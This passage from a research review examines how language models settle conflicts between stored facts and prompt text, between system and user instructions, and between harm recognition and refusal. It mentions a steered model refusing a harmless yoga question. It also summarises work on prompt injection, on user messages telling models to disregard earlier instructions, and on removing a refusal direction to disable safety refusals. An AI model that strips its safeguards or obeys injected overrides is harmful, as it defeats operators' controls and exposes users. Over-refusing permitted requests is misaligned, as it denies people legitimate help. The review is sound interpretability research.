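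In ordinary recall, MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about a subject at the subject's own token positions. Attention heads in later layers then collect the fact the question asks for. Paraselli and colleagues disabled these MLPs five layers at a time, which moved the models' preference toward the stated answer when the subject was given as a picture. The effect was much smaller when the subject was given as a name, so the MLPs seemed to contribute little of the stored fact in that case.

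One possible explanation is that these MLPs always contribute less when the subject appears as a name. Another is that they normally contribute just as much, but the false statement switches them off. To find out, the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. They measured the effect on the margin

$$M = \log P(\text{stored answer}) - \log P(\text{stated answer})$$

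For names, blocking this attention moved the margin strongly toward the stored answer. When the researchers also reset the MLPs' outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. For example, if *M* were −2 in the normal run, 3 with attention blocked, and −1.5 with the MLPs also reset, then 4.5 of the 5 points of change would have passed through the MLPs. For pictures, blocking attention had only a small effect, and resetting the MLPs changed little.

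This mechanism seems not to work on pictures because the network needs more layers to recognize them. By the time the representation of a pictured tower resembles that of its name, the MLPs have already added the tower's real location. The researchers tested this by running the model without the false statement, taking the picture's activations from a later layer, and inserting them at the first layer. The share of answers that came from stored knowledge then fell close to the level for names.

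Changing the prompt had similar effects. When the false statement referred to a picture instead of a name, the models gave more stored answers about named subjects. Using the same picture in the statement and the question lowered the share of stored answers about pictures, but using a different picture of the same subject lowered it less. Asking the models to reason first still left gaps of 16 to 31 percentage points between pictures and names.

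The false statement seems to act before the MLPs have written the stored fact, so this is closer to early selection than to suppression, the term Paraselli and colleagues use. As early selection predicts, the stored answer returns when the researchers block the statement early enough. However, *M* measures only the difference between the two answers, so the stored answer may still have some pull. The reset MLP outputs also came from a run in which the subject's tokens had access to the false statement, so those outputs might have supported the stated answer. That is unlikely to be the main effect, because disabling the MLPs for named subjects changed little.

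The mechanism is also not always strong enough to decide the answer. Even for named buildings, Ministral-3-8B usually gave the real country.

These results differ from those for GPT-2 XL, where the losing answer stayed active. That answer was stated in the prompt, and attention heads can copy it directly. A stored answer has to be retrieved first, so the network can prevent its pull from forming. This could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

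### When a familiar word gets a new meaning

A definition can contradict a word's usual associations in much the same way. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how strongly the old associations interfere with the new meaning. In one example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the prompt asks for a word related to "doctor" according to that glossary. "Forest" is correct, and "hospital" fits the old meaning. In a neutral version, a word with weaker associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor" throughout. For each prompt *x*, the preference for the correct answer is

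$$S(x) = \log P(\text{forest} \mid x) - \log P(\text{hospital} \mid x)$$

and the interference is the amount of this preference that the model loses when the familiar word is present:

$$\Delta = \text{average } S(x_{\text{neutral}}) - S(x_{\text{conflict}})$$

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the preference averaged 16.64 *nats* in the neutral versions and was 8.03 in the conflict version, so the interference was 8.61. A nat is a unit of the natural logarithm, and each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds of "forest" over "hospital" therefore fell from about 17 million to one to about 3,000 to one. The model would almost always answer correctly in both cases, so an accuracy test would miss the effect.

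Across 176 words and four phrasings of the definition, average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. It was smallest when a word was redefined as its opposite, as when "small" means "big" (1.16 nats), and largest for arbitrary pairs like "doctor" and "forest" (3.97 nats).

Interference also tended to be greater when the model had a stronger preference for the old associate before any redefinition, but each additional nat of that preference went with only about 0.11 nats more interference. If the old association kept its full strength and simply opposed the definition, the figure should be closer to 1. The definition may therefore weaken the old association without removing it. This comparison is rough because the original preference also reflects differences between the two answer words, such as how common they are.

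Wang used activation patching to see which activations could undo the interference on the opposite-meaning items in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The patch copied activations from the neutral version at the redefined word, its new meaning, and the redefined word where it recurs in the question. This restored 92% to 106% of the lost preference. In four of the models, the old associate's logit fell by 3.1 to 5.6, while the correct answer's changed by less than 1.8. This is consistent with the old meaning staying active alongside the new one but being outweighed.

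The drop in the old associate's logit is weak evidence on its own. That logit fell at least as far when the patched activations came from unrelated items, but those patches did not restore the preference for the correct answer because that answer's logit fell even more. Wang also did not measure the old meaning separately at any layer. The study shows that the old meaning still affects the output probabilities, but not that both meanings are active at the same layer and token position.

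Interference can also cause outright errors. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the Stroop task, with a written label in place of the ink color. The models had to name the color in the label and ignore the color word.

| | Accuracy when word and label agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Answers with the word on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
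| Models | 93% | 56% | 38% |
| Humans, original task | 98% | 93% | 4% |

In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 percentage points more than in humans, and the uncertainty range for this difference included zero. These results describe only behavior, so they don't show whether a model that answers with the word had a weaker pull toward the label or never linked the label to the question.

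### What decides the winner

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the false-capital experiment with 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers. This is partly because small models often don't know the fact. For example, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors even without a false statement, so those prompts caused no conflict.

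Replacing the single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of stated answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57). The passage's length does not explain this, because adding unrelated text did not have the same effect in every model. A paragraph about plant cells, placed after the false sentence, raised Pythia-2.8B's share of stated answers from 29% to 93% but lowered the share in some other models by up to 39 points.

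The wording of the question could reverse the outcome. Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital in the usual question format, but favored it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Training after the initial text-prediction stage had no consistent effect. It raised the average share of stored answers by 21 percentage points in Ministral-3's instruction-tuned models and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3. In 17 of the 31 models, the stored answer was favored more for countries that are mentioned more often, but Qwen3-32B showed essentially no such relationship.

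In every model family, the logit lens showed the two answers separating clearly only in the second half of the network. This doesn't rule out the early effect that Paraselli and colleagues found, because the lens was applied only at the last token. It could miss an early change at the subject's tokens until later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt.

How often larger commercial models follow a false statement in the prompt also depends on the setting. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, each with a sentence stating a false answer. When that sentence was the only other text in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85% and 84%. In this second setting, all five models followed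 the false sentence less often when the question was about a better-known subject. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 85% of the time for the least-known subjects and 54% for the best-known.

The earlier answer adds a second source to the prompt, so the conflict is no longer just between stored knowledge and text. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement, it chose the true one 98% of the time, and it seemed to copy the answer from that statement instead of recalling it. Claude could likewise copy from its own previous reply.

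Instructions had the largest effect. The five models followed the false statement nearly every time when told to use only the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

### From facts to behaviors

Factual conflicts can guide the study of conflicts between behaviors. If suppression depends on timing, an instruction against giving commands could prevent the help-desk model's pull toward the command from forming, but only if the network connects the instruction to the request early enough. A researcher could test this by blocking attention from the request to the instruction and measuring whether the pull toward the command grows.

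The circuits probably transfer less well. The memory head in Pythia-1.4B did not work for facts outside geography, and two context heads in Gemma-2b reversed their roles when the same kind of false claim came in a longer passage. These heads are unlikely to do the same job in a conflict between complying and refusing. Refusing also differs from recalling a capital, a single name that the network retrieves from information about a country, because a refusal develops over many words and can follow from many different requests.

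The behavioral case closest to the factual experiments is a user who insists on a false claim, since the falsehood is in the prompt there too. In that case, though, the model may also be pulled toward pleasing the user. The prompts in most of the factual experiments didn't specify which source the model should trust. System prompts often set such priorities, and a network might handle an explicit rule differently from a false statement.

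## System instructions against user instructions

When a company tells its help-desk model never to give out commands and a user asks for one, the model is supposed to follow the company's instruction. This principle is called the *instruction hierarchy*, and it ranks the sources of text in a prompt by authority. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) rank the system prompt first, followed by the user, the earlier conversation, and the output of tools such as a web search. A model should follow a lower source only where it does not conflict with a higher one.

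In the factual conflicts, the network had to retrieve one answer from training and could copy the other from the prompt. When system and user instructions conflict, both are in the prompt, so attention could carry either or both to the last token. Researchers can predict fairly well which instruction the model will follow, but they know much less about what happens to the other one.

### Which instruction models follow

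In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pairs of conflicting demands that a program can check, such as writing in English versus French, or writing at least 10 sentences versus fewer than 5. They combined six such pairs with 100 tasks, putting one demand in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then swapping the two. When given only one demand, the six models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two demands conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt's demand between 10% (Qwen-7B) and 46% (GPT-4o mini) of the time on average.

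Some of these failures reflect what a model tends to write anyway. All six models favored lowercase over capitals and tended to leave out required keywords, regardless of which instruction came from the system prompt and which from the user. Qwen-7B was strongly biased toward answers under 50 words, and Llama-8B was biased toward answers over 300. Qwen-7B is therefore more likely to follow a user who asks for a short answer over a conflicting system prompt, whatever authority it gives each source. Camassa and Shiller found a similar effect when they set repeated examples against an instruction.

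Geng and colleagues then put both demands in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different status. They calculated the share of replies that followed the higher-status source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one demand.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* article over personal blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
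| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue produced a higher rate than the system role did. Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb social hierarchies from the vast amount of ordinary text in pretraining, whereas the system role appears only in later training. But a higher rate does not always mean that the cue worked, because the experimenters varied which demand came from which source, so a cue with no effect should give about 50%. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often than the CEO, and only the majority cue clearly moved it in the expected direction.

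Newer models can still stop following the system's instruction as a conversation goes on. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it to rewrite a reply in French. With one unrelated exchange in between, it kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. When they instead asked whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, the model detected the conflict almost perfectly. It could still retrieve the English-only rule even when it didn't follow it.

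### Separating authority from position

The system prompt comes before the user's message, and order itself can affect which instruction a model follows. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when a single instruction contains two conflicting constraints, models are more likely to satisfy the later one. A model that seems to favor the user's instructions might just be following whichever instruction came last.

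Balp-Straffon and colleagues built a benchmark that controls for this. It contains 41 pairs of incompatible constraints on language, formatting, word choice, tone and content, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) and replying in plain English. They tested eight models under four conditions.

| Condition | Constraint in system prompt | Constraint in user's message | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
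| A | One | None | Check that the model can obey the system prompt |
| B | None | One | Check that the model can obey the user |
| C | One | The opposite one | See which source wins |
| D | None | Both | See which constraint wins when both have the same source |

The experimenters tested each pair in both arrangements with 50 tasks. In condition C, they also combined five wordings of the system's instruction with five wordings of the user's. The four conditions totaled 114,800 prompts per model. When given only one constraint, every model obeyed it at least 94% of the time. In condition C, the share of replies that followed the system's constraint ranged from 10% to 96% across models, so these differences come from how the models handle the conflict.

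The researchers isolated the effect of the system role with the *System Authority Delta*, which is system compliance in condition C minus the rate at which the model followed the first constraint in condition D, using the plainest wording. If a model follows the first of two user constraints 40% of the time, but follows the same constraint only 10% of the time when it is in the system prompt, the delta is −0.30.

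| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

The last three models were less likely to follow an instruction when it was moved into the system prompt, which position alone cannot explain. Gemma-3-27B's near-zero result is easier to explain, because its prompt format has no separate system role and pastes the system's text into the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size.

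The wording of the conflict also affected the groups differently. When the user's message told the model to disregard earlier instructions, the two Llama models followed the system instruction at most 2% of the time. Compliance did not drop similarly in the three models with clearly positive deltas. Stating that the system instruction had absolute priority raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed it in Llama-3.1-8B.

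### Reading the winner from activations

Llama-3.1-8B almost always followed the user's instructions over the system's, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues could still predict its choices from its activations. Their probe was 97% accurate, compared with 80% using surface features alone. When they shuffled Llama's outcome labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. They found similar signals in Qwen2.5-7B (95%, compared with 75%) and gpt-oss-20b (93%, compared with 77%).

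They tried three ways of finding a direction. The simplest, difference in means, reached 81% in Llama. Logistic regression reached 92%. The most accurate was the *mass-mean* direction, which corrects the difference in means for how activations vary within each group:

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

Here μ<sub>+</sub> is the average activation when the model follows the system instruction, μ<sub>−</sub> is the average when it follows the user instruction, and Σ is the covariance of activations within the two groups. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little within each group, because even a small difference between the averages is informative there.

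The three directions were surprisingly different. The difference in means and the mass-mean direction were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.022 in absolute value. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of constraint averaged 50% accuracy on the others, compared with 68% on their own. In gpt-oss-20b, the averages were 56% and 65%. The signal therefore did not behave like a general indicator that the model will follow the system instruction over the user's.

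Another check showed that a probe can predict which instruction the model will follow without detecting a conflict between them. In both of those models, accuracy remained high when the researchers trained and tested a probe at the end of the system prompt, before the model had read the user's message. The activations at that point cannot contain a pull toward the user's demand, so the probe must be using information about the system instruction, such as which constraint it imposes and how forcefully. That is enough to predict the outcome if, for example, the model rarely writes in capitals no matter who asks. A probe at the last prompt token has access to both instructions, but it could still rely partly on the same information.

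### Why the best probe steered poorly

To test whether these directions affect the choice, Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the 41 pairs: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They generated 768 replies for each setting. Without steering, the model followed the system instruction 13.2% of the time on these pairs.

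The most effective direction was the average of the directions from four logistic-regression probes, each trained on one of the four pairs at layer 12. Adding it to the activations while the model wrote its reply raised system compliance to 39.5% at a strength of 5 and to 53.0% at a strength of 7. At a strength of 5, none of the four directions exceeded 26% when used alone. The mass-mean direction, which separated the outcomes best, reached 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

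A two-dimensional example shows how the best separator can be a poor control. Suppose that the two groups' averages differ by 2 along one axis, where activations have a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.2 along another, where the standard deviation is 0.1. The groups are one standard deviation apart on the first axis and two on the second. The variances are 4 and 0.01, so the mass-mean direction is

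$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}) = \left(\frac{2}{4},\ \frac{0.2}{0.01}\right) = (0.5,\ 20)$$

This direction points almost entirely along the second axis, so adding one unit of it moves the activation ten standard deviations along that axis and hardly at all along the first. If the first axis influences the reply, adding the direction distorts the activation without changing the choice. Something similar may have happened in Llama, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

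The 53% figure excludes replies that a set of rules marked as broken. This matters because another direction appeared to produce 27.6% compliance while 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops. Some errors remain because the program that checked for the present tense mainly looked for the absence of past-tense verbs, so it sometimes accepted replies in the future tense.

The results for individual pairs also suggest that the direction does more than favor system instructions. For lists and greetings, compliance exceeded 65% whichever option the system instruction specified. For JSON and tense, steering worked for only one of the two options. For example, it got the model to write plain English when the system instruction called for it, but not to write JSON when the instruction called for that. On those two pairs, the direction may have favored a particular format or tense rather than the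 system instruction.

The lists and greetings show that information about the system's instruction remained available, because the model could not otherwise have produced whichever option the system requested. But these results don't show that the losing instruction still exerted a pull before the intervention. The probes detected only the winning instruction, and steering may have created the pull toward the system's instruction.

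### Two instructions acting on the same word

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) came closer to measuring the two pulls separately. Zeng gave Llama-3.1-8B about 120,000 conflict prompts, some with system and user instructions and others with the social cues from *Control Illusion*. Zeng first trained probes to predict whether the model would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. The probes improved quickly up to about layer 10, and their *AUC* rose above 0.89. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

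The probe directions for system-user conflicts were nearly perpendicular to those for social conflicts, while the directions for the three social cues resembled one another. The model may therefore settle the two kinds of conflict differently. However, the social prompts put both demands in the user's message, so the probes may partly reflect this difference in layout. Low cosines are also weak evidence on their own, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that different methods gave nearly perpendicular directions even for the same conflicts.

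Zeng's second experiment used attribution to measure how each instruction affected the first word of the reply. For every attention head, Zeng calculated how much the tokens of each instruction directly raised or lowered the logit of the word the model was about to write. If *C*<sub>A</sub> is the total from the higher-ranked instruction and *C*<sub>B</sub> the total from the lower-ranked one, their shares are

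$$S_A = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_B}, \qquad S_B = \frac{C_B}{C_A + C_B}$$

The shares add up to 1, but one of them is negative when one instruction raises the word's logit and the other lowers it.

| | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked instruction has the larger share | 6.52% | 71.01% |
| The two shares have opposite signs | 25.61% | 16.42% |
| Higher-ranked share is positive and the other negative | 10.92% | 71.74% |

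In about a quarter of the system-user prompts, the two instructions pushed the same word's logit in opposite directions in a single forward pass. (The conference abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%.) This result is better evidence for two active pulls than a probe's accuracy, because it separates the two instructions' effects.

The last row probably gives percentages of the opposing cases only, although the paper describes all of these figures as percentages of all prompts. The cases in the last row are a subset of those in each of the other two rows, so its percentages could not be higher than theirs if all three rows were percentages of all prompts. But the last row has 71.74% for consensus prompts, against 16.42% in the row above, and 10.92% for system-user prompts, against 6.52% in the first row. If its figures are percentages of the opposing cases, the last row covers about 2.8%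 of all system-user prompts and 11.8% of all consensus prompts, which is consistent with both of the other rows.

Even on this reading, an instruction can have a positive share when it lowered the logit of the word the model wrote. Suppose the system's tokens contribute −3 to the word's logit and the user's contribute +1. The total is −2, so the system's share is +1.5 and the user's is −0.5. When the signs differ, the positive share always goes to the contribution that is larger in magnitude, whether it raises or lowers the logit. The last row therefore shows which instruction had the stronger direct effect, not which one the model obeyed.

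The 25.61% figure could also overestimate or underestimate how often the pulls compete, because a logit matters only relative to other logits. Suppose the user asks for French, the system prompt specifies English, and the model is about to write "Je". If the system prompt's tokens lower the logits of "Je" and "The" by 1 each, Zeng's method records opposition, although the choice between the languages has not changed. If they raise "Je" by 1 and "The" by 4, the method records agreement, although the net effect favors English by 3. Measuring each instruction's effect on the difference between the two logits would avoid both errors.

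The measurement also adds up contributions from all layers, so it can't show whether the two instructions acted at different depths. It leaves out the MLPs and any indirect effects of the attention heads. The first word may reveal little about some conflicts, such as those over how many sentences to write.

Zeng also tried to transfer the influence of social consensus to the system prompt. The steering vector was the average activation on consensus prompts minus the average on system-user prompts, taken from the MLP at layer 12. In one example, the system instruction was to use the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user instruction was to use it fewer than 2 times. Strong steering raised the count from 4 to 20. When the instructions were swapped, steering with the same vector produced 339 uses, so it increased repetition of the word regardless of which instruction called for it.

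Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector also changed the outputs. In one test, the system instruction required fewer than 5 words and the user instruction more than 30 for a question about China's capital. At high strength, both the steering vector and a random vector shortened the reply, so the shorter reply is weak evidence about the effect of the steering direction itself. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared several kinds of direction, but none of them was random. Some of their directions had weaker effects, which makes it unlikely that a push in any direction would have worked equally well, but a random control would have tested this directly.

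### Amplifying what is already there

A later experiment intervened on the two instructions themselves. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed how much later tokens receive from each one. At layer *l*, an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens of the prompt:

$$o^{l} = \sum_t \alpha_t^{l}\, v_t^{l}$$

Here α<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight on token *t*, and the *value vector* *v*<sub>t</sub> is the information the head copies from it. The researchers used attribution to find heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the predicted word than the system's did. In those heads, they multiplied the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. On conflicts from *Control Illusion*, this raised compliance with the system's instruction from below 18% to between 70%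 and 92% in two Llama models and one Qwen model.

Unlike ordinary steering, this intervention multiplies existing contributions, so it cannot create one that was absent. Suppose a head adds 1 toward English from the system's instruction and 3 toward French from the user's. Multiplying the first by 3.5 gives English a lead of 0.5. If the system's contribution had been 0, it would still be 0. In a version applied to each whole message, amplifying the system's values and leaving the user's unchanged raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 6.8% to 42.5%. Some information from the system's instruction was therefore reaching later tokens even on prompts where the model normally followed the user.

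Still, that contribution may have been too weak to affect the reply until the researchers amplified it. A direct test of coexistence would remove the system instruction's contribution on prompts where the model follows the user's instruction, and check whether the margin in favor of the user's instruction grows. It is also unclear whether the selected heads form a stable circuit for setting priorities, because changing every head worked about as well, although it increased the rate of repetitive output from 0.02% to 0.29%.

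Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, did remove each source, but from the prompt instead of the activations. They defined the influence of a source *R* as the change in the probabilities for the first token when its text is missing:

$$I(R) = \text{JSD}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{prompt}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{prompt without } R)\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In conflicts, the user's text often had more influence than the system's, even when the model obeyed the system. The user's message usually contains the task as well as the conflicting demand, so removing it would change the first word whichever instruction the model followed. Its greater influence therefore need not reflect a strong losing pull. The divergence also has no sign, so it cannot show whether a source made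 the chosen reply more or less likely.

### When inserted text replaces the task

A *prompt injection* is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that is meant to replace the instructions a model was given. It creates a conflict between two whole tasks. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, used linear probes at each layer to distinguish runs in which the model carried out its original task from runs in which it carried out the injected one. The signal remained detectable across different models, injected tasks and ways of inserting them, and on existing benchmarks. Steering along a single direction made models stick to the original task more often while largely preserving their general ability to follow instructions.

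This signal seems to generalize better than the one Balp-Straffon and colleagues found, perhaps because switching tasks changes more of the computation than switching between two formats. But the probe again detects only the outcome, so the original task may have stayed active and been outweighed, despite the word "overwrite". The steering result at least shows that the original task can sometimes be restored after text is injected.

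Instructions that a model doesn't follow can stay encoded in its activations while it replies. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter to turn activations from the reply into a list of the prompt's instructions. They tested it on 1,500 adversarial prompts with harmful requests, none of which Qwen3.5-9B carried out, and it recovered about 62% of the adversarial instructions. The interpreter could be inferring some of these from what the reply itself revealed. When the researchers stopped the reply's tokens from attending to the prompt, it still recovered 54% of the instructions on the main test prompts, compared with 77% normally. Gressel and colleagues also point out that their labels don't record which instructions shaped the reply, so a recovered instruction may have had no pull on it.

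*Instruction Anchor* (2026) measures both sides of a conflict separately. The conflict is between types of input, such as text and images, and an instruction tells the model which one to use. The study tracks one reading for the favored side and one for the competing side through the layers, and compares runs in which the model obeyed with runs in which it did not. It concludes that early attention layers pass information along without distinguishing the two sides, and that a small number of heads in the deep layers largely determine which input the model uses. No second instruction competes with the first in this setting.

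## Recognizing harm and refusing as separate signals

Safety training can make the help-desk model refuse a request without being told to. When a model instead answers a harmful request, a pull toward refusing may have been present but outweighed, or the model may have recognized the harm without forming any tendency to refuse. Telling these cases apart requires measuring recognition and refusal separately, but the early experiments combined them.

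### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, at each layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. They kept the direction that controlled refusal best. Removing this direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

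The removal hardly changed most scores on general tests, so refusal seemed to be controlled separately from the model's general abilities. It disabled refusal less completely in Llama-2-7B. The altered model complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark when it had no system prompt, but with 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

The researchers also cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The models normally refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the comparison varied harmfulness and refusal together.

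### Different refusals with a shared control

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strong steering along any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of prompts, whether or not a refusal was appropriate. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. For example, one direction led the model to stress that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

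Refusal rates this high leave little room for differences between directions, although weaker steering produced a similar pattern. One exception was Qwen-7B-Chat, where the direction for incomplete questions left refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of refusals across the test prompts, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. Sparse autoencoders showed a small core of features active across the categories and many others specific to a topic or style. The mixed direction may have reversed more refusals because it captures the core better. Joad and colleagues also report that safety refusals collapsed when they removed the main safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing the same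 direction in Gemma reversed only 2% of refusals.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for safety with refusals due to lack of knowledge, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's apology that it had no record of Michael Batkin. The researchers built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unknowable, a request for something sensitive, and a nearly identical version of each that the model could answer. They found a direction for each type of refusal by subtracting the model's activations on the answerable prompts from those on the refused prompts. Across six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79.

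They also projected each direction onto the line midway between the two and got values of 0.92 to 0.95. This is not additional evidence of overlap, because the projection follows from the cosine *c*:

$$\text{projection} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

A probe trained on safety refusals identified ignorance refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on ignorance refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Features specific to ignorance became prominent only in the last layers. Son and colleagues therefore propose a "commit-then-specify" process, in which the network first commits to refusing and then represents the reason. However, the gap in probe accuracy already appeared in early layers, so the network may distinguish the reasons well before the last layers. The late features may affect how the reply explains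 the refusal more than whether the model refuses.

### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so it doesn't have to settle on a refusal at the last prompt token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four such models on 1,946 prompts, sampling five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. Replies that followed the same chain varied much less than replies to the same prompt overall.

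In a version of Llama-8B trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, whether the model complied sometimes depended on the first sentence of its chain of thought. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may not be typical, because the researchers chose prompts for which compliance depended strongly on the chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome developed more gradually. Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so a single direction does not separate refusal from other abilities as cleanly in these models.

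In several poorly aligned reasoning models, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*) found that a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped suddenly at the last few tokens before the reply. They call this drop the *refusal cliff*. The probe learned from harmful requests that were refused and ordinary requests that were answered, so it has the same problem as the 2024 direction, and its high score during the reasoning could partly reflect recognition of harm.

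An intervention gives better evidence that refusal itself was involved. At the cliff, some attention heads raised the refusal score and others lowered it. Disabling some of the heads that lowered it, about 3% of all heads, cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The same forward pass therefore contained contributions for and against refusing, even though their total was low.

The first word of a chain of thought is a poor guide to these pulls. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens to compare words such as "Okay" and "Sorry" across layers. Affirmative words rose toward the top of the ranking in the deep layers whether or not the model went on to give harmful instructions. In a reasoning model, "Okay" may just start the reasoning, so its high rank does not show a pull toward complying.

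### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests in which one occurs without the other. Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that models had answered and harmless requests that models had refused. The researchers had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens after the instruction were missing, so they compared the last instruction token with the last prompt token.

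The researchers measured whether each mismatched request was closer to the harmful requests that the models had correctly refused or to the harmless ones they had correctly answered. Harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the refused harmful ones at the last instruction token, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the last prompt token. This mirrors the pattern for harmless requests that the model refuses, such as the Python question. Among the neighboring tokens the researchers tested, only the last instruction token grouped both types of mismatched request by harmfulness in every model.

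The grouping at the last prompt token could also arise because the network misjudges answered harmful requests as harmless there. The activations would then still be grouped by the network's judgment of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection and rely on steering to answer it.

Measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token has its own weakness, because requests can end in different tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the token ending the instruction explained the readings along the harm direction. If harmful requests in a dataset end with a period more often than harmless ones do, the direction will partly measure punctuation. It probably measures something else too, because after a correction for the last token, readings from models trained on the same data still had an average correlation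 of 0.74 for most of the datasets.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals alone were not evidence that the directions had different functions.

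In the *reply-inversion test*, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request therefore calls for a word of agreement, and "No", which often appears in refusals, now means that the request is harmless.

| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of adding the refusal direction |
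|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Adding it gives "Certainly" | Usually still "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracting it gives "No" | "No" |

Adding the refusal direction pushed the answer toward "No", even in the bomb example. Adding either direction should have pushed it toward "Certainly" if both represented harmfulness, so the two directions have different functions.

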